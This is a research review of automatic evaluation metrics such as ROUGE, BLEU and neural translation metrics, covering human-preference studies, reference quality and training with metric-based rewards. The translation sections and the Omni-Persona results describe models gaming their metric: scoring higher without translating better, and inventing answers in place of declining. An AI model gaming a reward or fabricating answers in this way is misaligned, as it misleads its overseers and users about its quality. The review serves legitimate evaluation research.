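The F1 formula gives a rough idea of where the seven points went. Summaries of CNN articles averaged about 68 words from text-davinci-002 and 58 from BRIO, and the references average 46. With their ROUGE-1 scores of 31.9 and 38.5, this works out at about 18 matching words for text-davinci-002 and 20 for BRIO. Had text-davinci-002 fitted its 18 matches into 58 words, it would have scored about 34.7, so length accounts for less than half of the gap. On the BBC articles the same calculation gives about 7 matches against 11, and length accounts for about a quarter of a 21-point gap. (The word counts come from the 2022 articles and the scores from the older ones, so these are estimates.)

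On Reddit, the smaller preference-trained model matched more of the reference than its supervised baseline did, and lost points only because its summaries were longer. On news, text-davinci-002 matches fewer of the reference's words even though its summaries are longer, because their content and wording are different.

T0's scores also suggest that training on the references matters most. T0 was trained on CNN, the Daily Mail and XSum, and it beats text-davinci-002 on ROUGE-L for all three. On Newsroom, which T0 was not trained on, text-davinci-002 leads 22.2 to 21.4.

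Goyal and colleagues ran their reader study on newer articles than the ones they used for ROUGE, which could explain why the two results disagree. They noticed no difference in the quality of text-davinci-002's summaries on the older articles, but they didn't run the reader study on them. The ratings from Zhang and colleagues largely rule out this explanation, because they come from the standard datasets and the researchers computed ROUGE on the same systems. On CNN/DailyMail, raters scored text-davinci-002 slightly above BRIO on all three qualities, but the models trained on the references still had higher ROUGE-L scores.

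### Older scores that need no reference

If bad references were the only problem, scores that don't use references should do better. Goyal and colleagues tested seven such scores. The table shows how each one ranks the systems, with D for text-davinci-002, B for BRIO and T for T0.

| | What it estimates | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Which summary they would like to see | D, B, T | D, T, B |
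| SUPERT | Similarity to sentences it picks from the article as important | B, D, T | D, T, B |
| BLANC | How much the summary helps a language model understand the article | B, D, T | D, T, B |
| QuestEval | Whether article and summary give the same answers to questions | T, B, D | B, D, T |
| QAFactEval | The same, with different components | B, T, D | D, T, B |
| FactCC | Whether the article supports the summary | D, T, B | D, T, B |
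| DAE | The same | B, T, D | D, T, B |
| SummaC | The same | B, T, D | D, T, B |

No score ranks the systems in the same order as the readers on CNN, but six of the seven do on XSum. Goyal and colleagues count this as failure because no score matches the readers on both datasets and a developer with a new dataset would not know which result to expect.

The success on XSum may also have little to do with quality. Goyal and colleagues noticed that summaries with more new wording tended to score lower. On BBC articles, text-davinci-002 stays closest to the source, with 16% of its words not occurring in the article, compared with about 25% for the other two. On CNN articles, BRIO stays closest, at 12%, and five of the seven scores rank it first. A score that rewarded copying would rank the same systems first. But text-davinci-002 also invents less than the XSum-trained models, and the factuality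 scores may have ranked it first on XSum for that reason. These data can't separate the two explanations.

DAE, a factuality metric, gave text-davinci-002's CNN summaries 0.67 and BRIO's 0.76, yet Goyal and colleagues rarely found errors when they read text-davinci-002's summaries. A factuality score need not predict which summary people like, since an accurate summary can be dull, but text-davinci-002's lower score would be justified only if its summaries contained more errors than BRIO's.

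They offer two explanations. FactCC and DAE score summaries without a reference, but their developers trained them on reference summaries as correct examples, so both learned to reward the style of the datasets. QuestEval and QAFactEval avoid this problem, but their developers had tested them only on existing benchmarks and on systems trained to imitate references. The developers chose the question-writing and question-answering components to catch those systems' mistakes, and text-davinci-002 makes different ones.

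### How OpenAI trained text-davinci-002

Goyal and colleagues refer to the model's "RLHF training", meaning reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe for preference training. OpenAI's documentation contradicts this description, so the seven-point gap can't simply be attributed to preference training.

The first hint was a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), which describes the standard recipe. The footnote says that the models on sale to customers used the same human data with a "similar but slightly different training method", but the announcement does not name text-davinci-002. OpenAI published a fuller index of its models late that year. Comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post whose author had wrongly assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained by RLHF, cite the index as saying that OpenAI used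 a method called FeedME. This is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* cites the same index and gives the same account, and adds that the next model, text-davinci-003, did use PPO against a reward model.

Text-davinci-002 learned from human ratings, but only by imitating top-rated outputs. This method does not compare two answers or lower the probability of the worse one. According to one commenter on the forum post, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models. If some of those models had gone through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 may have picked up some effects of preference training by imitating their outputs, but OpenAI did not specify how it had trained those models.

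The news study cannot measure what preference training does to ROUGE scores, because it compares finished systems that differ in size, data and training method. Most of the gap probably reflects whether a system had trained on the references. Isolating the effect of preference training requires a before-and-after comparison, like those on the Reddit posts. The study is still strong evidence against using ROUGE to choose between systems, since a developer who trusted even a 20-point lead would have chosen the less preferred system.

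### Paying writers for better references

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the references are good. They hired six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset, with three writers per article. The writers were asked for summaries of about 50 words, written as if for a newsletter, and earned $4 for each. To keep length from affecting the comparison, the researchers adjusted text-davinci-002's prompt until its summaries averaged 52 words, close to the writers' average of 53.

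| | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| text-davinci-002 | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Scraped references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

With the new summaries, the model's large lead over human text disappeared. Six annotators then compared the model's summaries with the writers' on 100 pairs and, as a group, preferred each equally often. Their agreement on overall preference, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each annotator's preference was fairly stable, but preferences differed between annotators. One annotator, who had written summaries for the project in a free, paraphrasing style, still chose the model's more literal ones 57% of the time.

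The quality of the references also affected how well ROUGE agreed with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a score ranks the systems exactly as people do and −1 if it reverses their order. With the scraped references, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail but −0.27 for faithfulness on XSum, so on XSum the systems that invented more tended to score higher. Across both datasets, the scores agreed with people best on the qualities for which people rated the references highly. When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L for XSum against the freelance writers' summaries, its correlation with faithfulness became much more positive.

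This was a small test of one score and one quality on 50 articles. Even with good references, ROUGE still depends on style. The freelance writers never copied a whole sentence, and the passages they took from an article averaged 2 words, compared with 12 for the model. A system scored against their summaries will still get a lower ROUGE for wording that half of the annotators liked. ROUGE is more useful for comparing similar systems. Among general language models on CNN/DailyMail, a model that scored more than five ROUGE-L points above another usually had better human ratings too, even with the scraped references.

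### Summarisation evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*References Matter* (2025) examines how the choice of references changes automatic scores. Three linguistics students hired for the study rated four language models' summaries and five human ones for each of 48 documents, and they usually rated the models' summaries higher. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares 14 automatic scores with human judgments on seven datasets and tests language models as judges to replace those scores.

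A larger study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), came to the opposite conclusion about human summaries. It compared human references with summaries from five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts ranging from Chinese novels and groups of news articles to European Union laws. Instead of grading the systems by ROUGE, the study had crowd workers rate informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately and then rank all six summaries. Model judges did the same but did not grade their own summaries. Four automated methods also broke the summaries into single claims and checked each against outside sources.

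People ranked the human summary above each model's 66% to 90% of the time. The human summaries scored highest on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored highest on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured models because a single overall judgment confuses fluency with content. Their data only partly support this, because their raters also preferred the human summaries in overall rankings. The raters scored informativeness and faithfulness before ranking, which may have directed their attention to content, and they were the 167 of 787 applicants whose ratings tracked those of experts. The documents are also often much longer than a news story, so there is more for a summary to leave out.

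The claim checks are relevant to the XSum problem. On articles that explain scientific papers to the public, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the checkers could consult only the paper. Their scores recovered when the checkers could use other sources, because the writers had added true background that the paper did not contain. A check against the source alone can't distinguish such additions from made-up claims.

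Wording influences model judges as well as ROUGE. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 model judgments, some of them on CNN/DailyMail articles. The judges preferred their own summaries more strongly when those summaries shared fewer words with the human ones.

*Information Satisfaction* (2026) starts from what a reader wants to know. Twenty people queried a system that summarises research papers and made 420 choices between summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 agreed only weakly with those choices, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.08 and 0.12. ROUGE was unlikely to agree closely, because the "reference" was just the titles of the retrieved papers strung together. But the two model judges were given the papers' abstracts, and their overall scores still agreed with the readers slightly less often than chance, at −0.04 and −0.10.

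## Chat answers: BLEU agrees with people when the references are strong

People often preferred a model's summary to the reference on Reddit and news articles, so a low ROUGE score could mean that the summary was better than the reference. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU with strong references, which some of the best language models of the time wrote for ordinary chat questions. The answer that a person preferred got the higher BLEU score in about three out of four pairs. Reward models trained to predict people's preferences agreed with them only slightly more often. The researchers then trained models with BLEU as the only reward.

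### Agreement with Chatbot Arena users

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chang and colleagues took about 900 answer pairs from a public set of these votes. They left out ties, along with questions and answers of fewer than 10 words or more than 512 tokens. The dataset has no references, so nine models wrote them, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. After the researchers dropped questions that some of these models refused to answer, 889 remained.

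| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with the user's vote |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27B | 77.6% |

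The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the 27B reward model, lower than the figure in the experiment section, and does not explain the difference. The table uses the experiment section's figures, which put BLEU 3.4 points behind this model; the introduction's figure would make the gap 1.4 points. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU comes close to the reward models, but the claim that it equals them depends on the introduction's figure.

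ROUGE agreed with labellers on at most 58% of the Reddit pairs, and better references only partly explain the higher rate here. Both summaries in a Reddit pair came from the same model, while an Arena pair usually compares answers from two different models, so the gap in quality is often easier to see. Even choosing the longer answer works better on the Arena pairs. But the first and fourth rows of the table use the same pairs and formula, and changing who wrote the reference changes the agreement rate by more than 11 points.

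In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a piece of financial advice is fraudulent and wants the verdict in JSON, a structured data format, with two named fields. Two answers correctly call the advice fraudulent, one in JSON and one in plain prose. The JSON answer gets a BLEU score of 8.7 out of 100, compared with 2.7 for the prose answer, because its field names and punctuation match the reference. The user also preferred the JSON answer. In another example, the words that match the reference include the correct figure for the world's population in 2000.

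A reward model has no reference answer to compare with, so it relies on what it learned about good answers in general. This may be why the average of the two scores, which Chang and colleagues first put on a common scale, agreed with users more often than either score alone.

### Quality, number and length of the references

With the 0.5B model's references, BLEU agreed with people less often than simply counting words, which needs no references and got 65.1%. The Arena votes date from 2023, while most of the models that wrote the references are from late 2024 or 2025, so the strong references were probably better than most of the answers BLEU ranked. On Reddit, by contrast, the references were often worse than the summaries being ranked.

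Using more references, up to five, also helped, since a good answer had more chances to match one. But the number of references changed along with their source, because the two-reference set combined Gemini and DeepSeek, and Claude was added only as the fourth. One Claude reference already gives more than 72%, so four more add about two points at most.

Gemini is a strong model, but its references did worse than Claude's. They were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference writers, agreement fell as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that the informative matches get lost. BLEU's penalty for answers shorter than the reference offers another explanation. Take two answers of 200 and 240 words with equally good n-gram precision:

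| Reference length | Penalty factor, 200 words | Penalty factor, 240 words | Advantage of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 words | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.3 times |
| 900 words | 0.030 | 0.064 | 2.1 times |

With the 900-word reference, the shorter answer wins only if its precision is more than twice that of the longer one. This makes BLEU behave much like a rule that picks the longer answer. Consistent with this, Gemini's 69.5% lies between that rule's 65.1% and Claude's figure.

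BLEU can fail on mathematics even when the reference is strong. On a larger set of 18,219 Arena pairs, with Claude's references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many ways of writing the same result. For example, if the reference ends "so the probability is 1/2", the wrong answer "so the probability is 1/3" matches four of its five words, while the correct answer "we get 0.5" matches none.

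### BLEU as the training reward

To train models with BLEU as the reward, Chang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes K answers to a prompt, eight in this experiment, and the reward function gives them scores R₁ to R_K. Each answer then gets an advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

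Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers have BLEU scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change them. Low BLEU scores for chat answers therefore don't matter, as long as better answers tend to score higher. But all eight answers come from one model, as in the Reddit pairs, so they are harder to rank with BLEU than the Arena answers.

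Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, most of them related to writing, from Tulu 3, a public training set. People wrote 45% of its reference answers, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model could barely handle chat prompts, so they first trained it to imitate the references for all 50,000. For comparison, they also trained one version of each model with the 8B reward model in place of BLEU and another only to imitate the references.

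GPT-4.1 mini judged the models' answers to four sets of chat questions. The table gives every result for Qwen2.5-7B and the averages for the other two models.

| Training | MT-Bench | ArenaHard v1 | ArenaHard v2 | WildBench | Average, Qwen 7B | Average, Qwen 3B | Average, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, first imitation stage only) | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
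| Imitation, one pass over the data | 67.3 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 72.1 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 76.8 | 29.8 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 70.8 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 65.4 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| The developer's own chat version | 78.8 | 37.9 | 17.1 | 70.9 | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. Compared with training on the reward model, the two Qwen models scored 1.3 and 2.4 points lower, and Llama scored 0.6 points higher. As a control, the researchers trained the Qwen models with random rewards, which had improved Qwen's mathematics in other work. The 7B model made no meaningful gain and the 3B model got worse, so the improvement under BLEU was not a side effect of running the algorithm.

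The third row makes the result less surprising. GRPO takes 1,250 steps to go through the 5,000 prompts once, and imitation training for the same number of steps did better than training with BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. The comparison is rough because the two methods use steps differently, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from the references, and that rewarding overlap with a good answer is another way to train a model to imitate it.

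Further runs on Qwen2.5-7B with only 1,000 prompts tested different references. The Tulu 3 references gave an average of 45.3, above the 44.6 from five times as many prompts, so a difference of about a point means little. Using five references per prompt gave 44.2. References from o4-mini gave 42.9, Claude 42.4, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 41.9 and DeepSeek-V3 41.2. Gemini's gave 34.6, barely above the untrained model. Its references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training, so it usually could not match their length. Among the other reference models, strength made little difference to the score.

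### Human ratings and factual accuracy

Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. Counting ties in BLEU's favour, one judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5% of cases, so if that annotator called more than 5% of the pairs ties, the BLEU version lost more often than it won. At least one annotator declared a tie on 57 of the 120 prompts. Where both made a choice, they agreed only moderately better than chance. The results are consistent with the two models being about equally good, but a small sample and two raters cannot rule out a real difference.

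The most visible new habit of the BLEU-trained 7B model was beginning answers with "Certainly!", which it did 27% of the time. The word occurs in fewer than 1% of the references, so this was not a case of picking up phrases that match the references without improving the answer. The version trained with a reward model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen.

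They also checked facts with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. Precision is the share of claims with support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the typical number of claims for that dataset, capped at 1. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | FreshQA: F1 | Precision | LongFact: F1 | Precision | AskHistorians: F1 | Precision |
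|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 45.0 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 51.4 | 48.4 |
| Reward model | 60.7 | 56.0 | 87.0 | 81.6 | 50.5 | 45.0 |
| BLEU | 60.5 | 63.9 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 54.2 | 49.4 |

The BLEU-trained model has the highest precision on all three datasets, but VeriScore does not measure whether an answer is correct, and true but irrelevant statements can raise the score of a wrong answer. Asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and each gave a different, wrong date of birth. Most of the 19 claims in the BLEU-trained model's answer still passed VeriScore's check, including that Tanaka had lived through the Great Depression and had seen social changes.

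### Resemblance to other chat models

The models that wrote the strong references had all been preference-trained. A sceptic could therefore argue that BLEU only measures how much an answer resembles Claude or ChatGPT, and that its scores agree with people's judgements because people like how those models write.

The results with weak references count against the simplest version of this objection. Qwen2.5-0.5B is also a finished chat model, yet similarity to its answers predicted votes less well than length did, so the content of the reference must matter as well as its style. The precision results also support this, since web searches do not favour a writing style, though the VeriScore gains are small.

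The benchmark averages are much weaker evidence against the objection, because a model judged the answers, models wrote more than half of the training references, and model judges are biased toward certain lengths and styles. Chang and colleagues also did not train on the human-written references alone, which would have shown whether BLEU works as well when no chat model writes the references.

Resemblance to the references stops being a good guide to quality when the answers become better than the references. The experiments did not include a set of answers that people preferred to the references, the condition under which ROUGE failed on Reddit. A developer who graded a 2026 model against Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers would risk the same failure.

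### Other tests of overlap rewards

Models trained with learned rewards have done better in later comparisons. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) evaluated the BLEU-trained Llama model that Chang and colleagues released. A Llama model trained against a strong reward model beat it by an average of about 13 points on chat and creative writing. The winning model also writes out its reasoning before answering. In a separate comparison in the paper, reasoning raised a Llama model's average from 54.7 to 57.1, so it may explain a small part of the gap.

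*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. It applied GRPO to two small Qwen models with four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a reward model, and PrefBERT, a small trained scorer. A model judge rated the answers from training with the reward model or PrefBERT as substantially better than those from the overlap rewards or imitation. These Qwen models were already finished chat models, whereas Chang and colleagues started with models that had little or no chat training. This may explain the conflicting results, because a model that often ignores the question can gain a lot by moving towards any competent reference, while one that already answers well has less to gain. Neither paper tested this explanation.

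A reward can also look better than it is when the test measures something similar. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a model to answer spoken questions, using as the reward BLEU, one of several versions of ROUGE, or METEOR, another overlap score. Each reward gave the best result on its own score, usually with worse results on the others. BLEU had the highest average, but the measures in that average also compare answers with the references, so the result is poor evidence that the answers were more correct.

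Training can use a reference answer without counting words. The baselines in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) include BLEU and a method called RLPR, which bases the reward on the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer. A model judge can also be given the reference, and it can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

### Short factual answers: ROUGE rises with training

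*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a judge of this kind and found that ROUGE-L rose with reinforcement learning. The benchmark gives a model four personal profiles, each with a picture, a voice recording and a text. The model must identify a person from a face, a voice or a description, and answer a question about them, such as what they do for a living. In 359 of the 750 questions, the person is missing from the profiles and the model should decline to answer.

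They trained four models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Simple rules checked whether the model had matched the right face or voice. For open questions, a model judge compared the answer with a reference. ROUGE-L here measures recall only on the questions that have an answer. Calibrated accuracy is the share of all 750 questions that the model correctly answers or correctly declines to answer.

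| Model | ROUGE-L | Answerable questions judged correct | Declines when the person is missing | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 35.6 → 44.8 | 34.0% → 40.9% | 39.6% → 26.7% | 36.7% → 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.4 → 55.4 | 38.6% → 47.8% | 22.6% → 7.2% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 52.9 → 54.9 | 41.7% → 44.5% | 21.7% → 10.3% | 32.1% → 28.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 56.5 → 58.4 | 46.8% → 48.6% | 14.2% → 10.6% | 31.2% → 30.4% |

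All four models improved on answerable questions, according to both ROUGE-L and the judge. The reference contains a specific fact about one person, so a correct answer, unlike a good summary or piece of advice, has to share some of its words. The Qwen models' answers grew by fewer than two words on average, so length explains little of their 9- and 10-point gains in recall.

Fewer refusals explain more of the gain in recall. The 7B model attempted 82.1% of the answerable questions before training and 98.0% afterwards. If we assume that a refusal shares no words with the reference, its average recall on the questions it attempted rose only from about 55.3 to 56.5, so nearly all of its gain came from refusing less often. By the same calculation, about half of the 3B model's gain came from fewer refusals.

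ROUGE-L also tracked the judge's verdicts on single answers more closely after training, as the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.70. On Reddit, agreement between ROUGE and people fell to chance after preference training. The two results are not directly comparable, because Oh and colleagues used a model judge instead of people, and any judge that checks answers against the reference will agree with ROUGE-L to some extent for that reason alone. The verdicts were fairly stable, though. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new judge agreed with the old one on 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

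Calibrated accuracy fell for all four models, although the drops for the two Qwen models are small enough to be chance. The change in how often those two models decline to answer is too large to be chance. When the person was missing, the 7B model declined about one question in four or five before training. After training, it declined one in fourteen and made up an answer to most of the others. ROUGE-L still rose by ten points because it leaves those questions out.

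## Machine translation: one metric used both to train and to grade

BLEU was designed to score translations, but translation researchers now rely more on neural metrics, which are language models trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. These metrics match human ratings more closely than BLEU does, so developers also use them in training, for example to choose which of two translations a model should learn to produce. If developers then grade the model with the same metric, a higher score may mean that the translations are better, or only that the model has learned to score well on that metric.

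### A reference-free metric is also a translator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argued that this problem affects every score that needs no reference. A translation model assigns a number to each possible translation y of a source sentence x, and a search procedure looks for the translation with the highest number. A reference-free metric M also assigns a number to each pair of source and translation. Anyone can therefore use the metric as a translation model and search for

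$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} M(x, y)$$

No system can score higher than this output on the metric. BLEU cannot ordinarily be used for the same search because it needs a reference translation.

A simple search can find translations with very high scores. Prism-src, one of the metrics Deutsch and colleagues tested, is the average log probability that a multilingual translation model assigns to the words of a translation, so running that model as a translator finds high-scoring outputs directly. COMET-QE only scores text, so they used a strong translation model from Facebook to generate several candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the highest score. On German-to-English data from the 2019 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, the best competing system scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, and the search reached 0.478.

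Some of the high-scoring outputs were wrong. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill and only has "einen mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover. *Kater* also means tomcat, and the Prism-src search produced "he has only one powerful cat". This scored −0.4, higher than the correct reference at −1.6. On metrics that compare a translation with a reference, the search outputs were often average or worse among the competing systems.

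Human translations also scored badly. From German to English, only one competing system had a lower Prism-src score than the references. COMET-QE had less of this bias, probably because it was trained on human ratings of both human and machine translations.

Deutsch and colleagues also treated the output of each search as a reference and used BERTScore to measure how closely each system's translations resembled it. Across systems, this resemblance correlated with the Prism-src score at 0.95 on average and with the COMET-QE score at 0.92. Both metrics therefore behave much like a comparison with a single hidden, machine-written reference. A system that translates better than that reference loses points for differing from it, just as a Reddit summary could lose ROUGE points for improving on the original poster's.

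The study's weak point is that nobody rated the outputs of the searches. Deutsch and colleagues thought a fair comparison would cost too much, since people would have had to rate all the other systems again, so they used reference-based scores instead. Those scores can be badly wrong about good text, as the news summaries showed. Deutsch and colleagues also mention an earlier study of Prism-src that found no evidence that the metric's bias led it to rank systems wrongly.

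The formal equivalence between metrics and translators shows that someone can exploit a metric's errors, but only human ratings can show how large those errors are. A bilingual person who grades a translation against its source uses the same two inputs as the metric, yet searching for the translation that this person would grade highest is harmless if the grades are right.

### Contrastive Preference Optimization

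Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, also found that reference-free metrics scored some machine translations above human ones. Deutsch and colleagues had blamed the metrics for this, but Xu and colleagues blamed the references. They were trying to improve ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model that had stopped gaining from imitating human translations. They used two large reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, to compare its output with the professional reference translations in FLORES-200.

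| | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 85.31 | 88.82 | 87.85 | 94.42 |
| ALMA | 88.33 | 92.68 | 85.62 | 93.07 |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 94.66 | 87.30 | 94.21 |

The references lose only when the target language is English, possibly because of how FLORES-200 was made. Translators rendered English sentences into other languages, so an English "reference" is the original and the "source" is a translation.

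The paper's main example of a poor reference is a case of this. The English sentence is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." Michel Martelly was president of Haiti, and the sentence is about the fifth electoral council (CEP) of his presidency. The Chinese version says that Martelly was selected for the council for the fifth time. Xu and colleagues present GPT-4's translation as better than the reference. It is more faithful to the Chinese sentence, but it repeats the Chinese translator's mistake.

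Xu and colleagues built their training data from three translations of each sentence: the reference, ALMA's and GPT-4's. They averaged the two metrics' scores for each translation, took the highest-scoring one as the winner y_w and the lowest as the loser y_l, and discarded the third. This gave about 20,000 pairs across ten directions, from English into Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, and back. They also added a small number of pairs that people had judged, which made little difference.

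Their loss starts from DPO and removes the supervised baseline from the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big) - \log \pi(y_w\mid x)$$

The first term widens the gap in probability between winner and loser, with β = 0.1. The last term is the ordinary imitation loss applied to the winner. DPO runs a second model alongside the one being trained, which doubles the memory and time. This loss doesn't need the second model, and its imitation term keeps the trained model close to the winners instead of the baseline.

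Xu and colleagues justify dropping the baseline with a proof that their first term is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a version of the DPO loss. The proof replaces the baseline with an ideal model that gives each winner a probability of 1, and therefore each loser a probability of 0. This makes the constant infinite, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does. The experiments show that the loss needs both terms, and that adding the same imitation term to ordinary DPO improves its results considerably.

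### BLEU falls while the neural metrics rise

The next table shows average scores on the WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022. COMET-22 is a neural metric that also uses the reference.

| Out of English | BLEU | COMET-22 | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT competition winners | 38.98 | 88.40 | 84.81 | 93.78 |
| ALMA | 31.87 | 87.00 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| ALMA, imitating the preferred translations | 30.90 | 87.07 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
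| ALMA with DPO | 30.87 | 86.77 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| ALMA with CPO | 27.03 | 87.74 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

| Into English | BLEU | COMET-22 | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT competition winners | 43.55 | 85.60 | 81.19 | 87.13 |
| ALMA | 35.82 | 84.59 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| ALMA, imitating the preferred translations | 36.53 | 85.01 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| ALMA with DPO | 35.28 | 84.55 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
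| ALMA with CPO | 35.45 | 85.21 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

When translating from English, CPO lowered ALMA's BLEU score by 4.84 points but raised its score on every neural metric, including a gain of 3.08 points on KIWI-XXL. To interpret such gaps, Xu and colleagues use published estimates of how often a score difference of a given size agrees with people about which of two systems is better. According to these estimates, a lead of 3.35 BLEU points agrees with people 85% of the time, and a lead of 2.08 points on KIWI-XXL does so 90% of the time. Both of ALMA's score changes are larger than this, so the estimates lead to contradictory predictions with high confidence, that people will prefer the original model based on BLEU and the CPO version based on KIWI-XXL.

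Xu and colleagues favor the neural metrics and recommend that researchers stop using BLEU to evaluate strong systems. Their best example is the WMT winner for Czech-to-English translation, which scored 64.14 BLEU, 17 points above GPT-4, but almost three points below GPT-4 on XCOMET. They suspect that its developers trained it on text similar to the test set, which would increase word overlap without improving the translations. But COMET-22 also ranks this system first, with 89.00 to GPT-4's 87.26, so the disagreement is partly between scores that use a reference and scores that do not.

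### The checks for "cheating"

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the training pairs and to grade the resulting translations. They asked whether the translations had improved or had only moved closer to what the metrics score highly. To find out, they rebuilt the training data with only one of the two metrics and graded the new models with both.

| Metric that chose the pairs | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
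|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA before CPO) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| KIWI-XXL | 85.87 | 93.97 | 82.59 | 88.82 |
| XCOMET | 85.43 | 94.09 | 82.33 | 89.17 |

Each metric gives its highest score to the model trained on that metric's choices, but by less than half a point. Most of the gain also appears in the other metric's scores. This is weaker evidence of real improvement than it would be if the metrics were independent, because both belong to the COMET family, which the translation company Unbabel develops. A fault they share could raise both scores as easily as a real improvement would.

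Xu and colleagues therefore added BLEURT, a neural metric from outside the COMET family that compares the translation with a reference. BLEURT scores rose from 75.02 to 76.04 for translation out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 for translation into English. This makes it less likely that a fault specific to COMET metrics explains all of the improvement, but BLEURT is also a language model trained on human ratings and may share some of their errors.

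They also point out that DPO and imitation both lowered the metrics' scores for translation out of English, even with the same preferred translations. They argue that if a model could easily gain points without translating better, these methods should have gained some too. But this shows only that DPO and imitation were poor at raising the scores. A more effective method may both improve translations more and exploit more of the metrics' errors.

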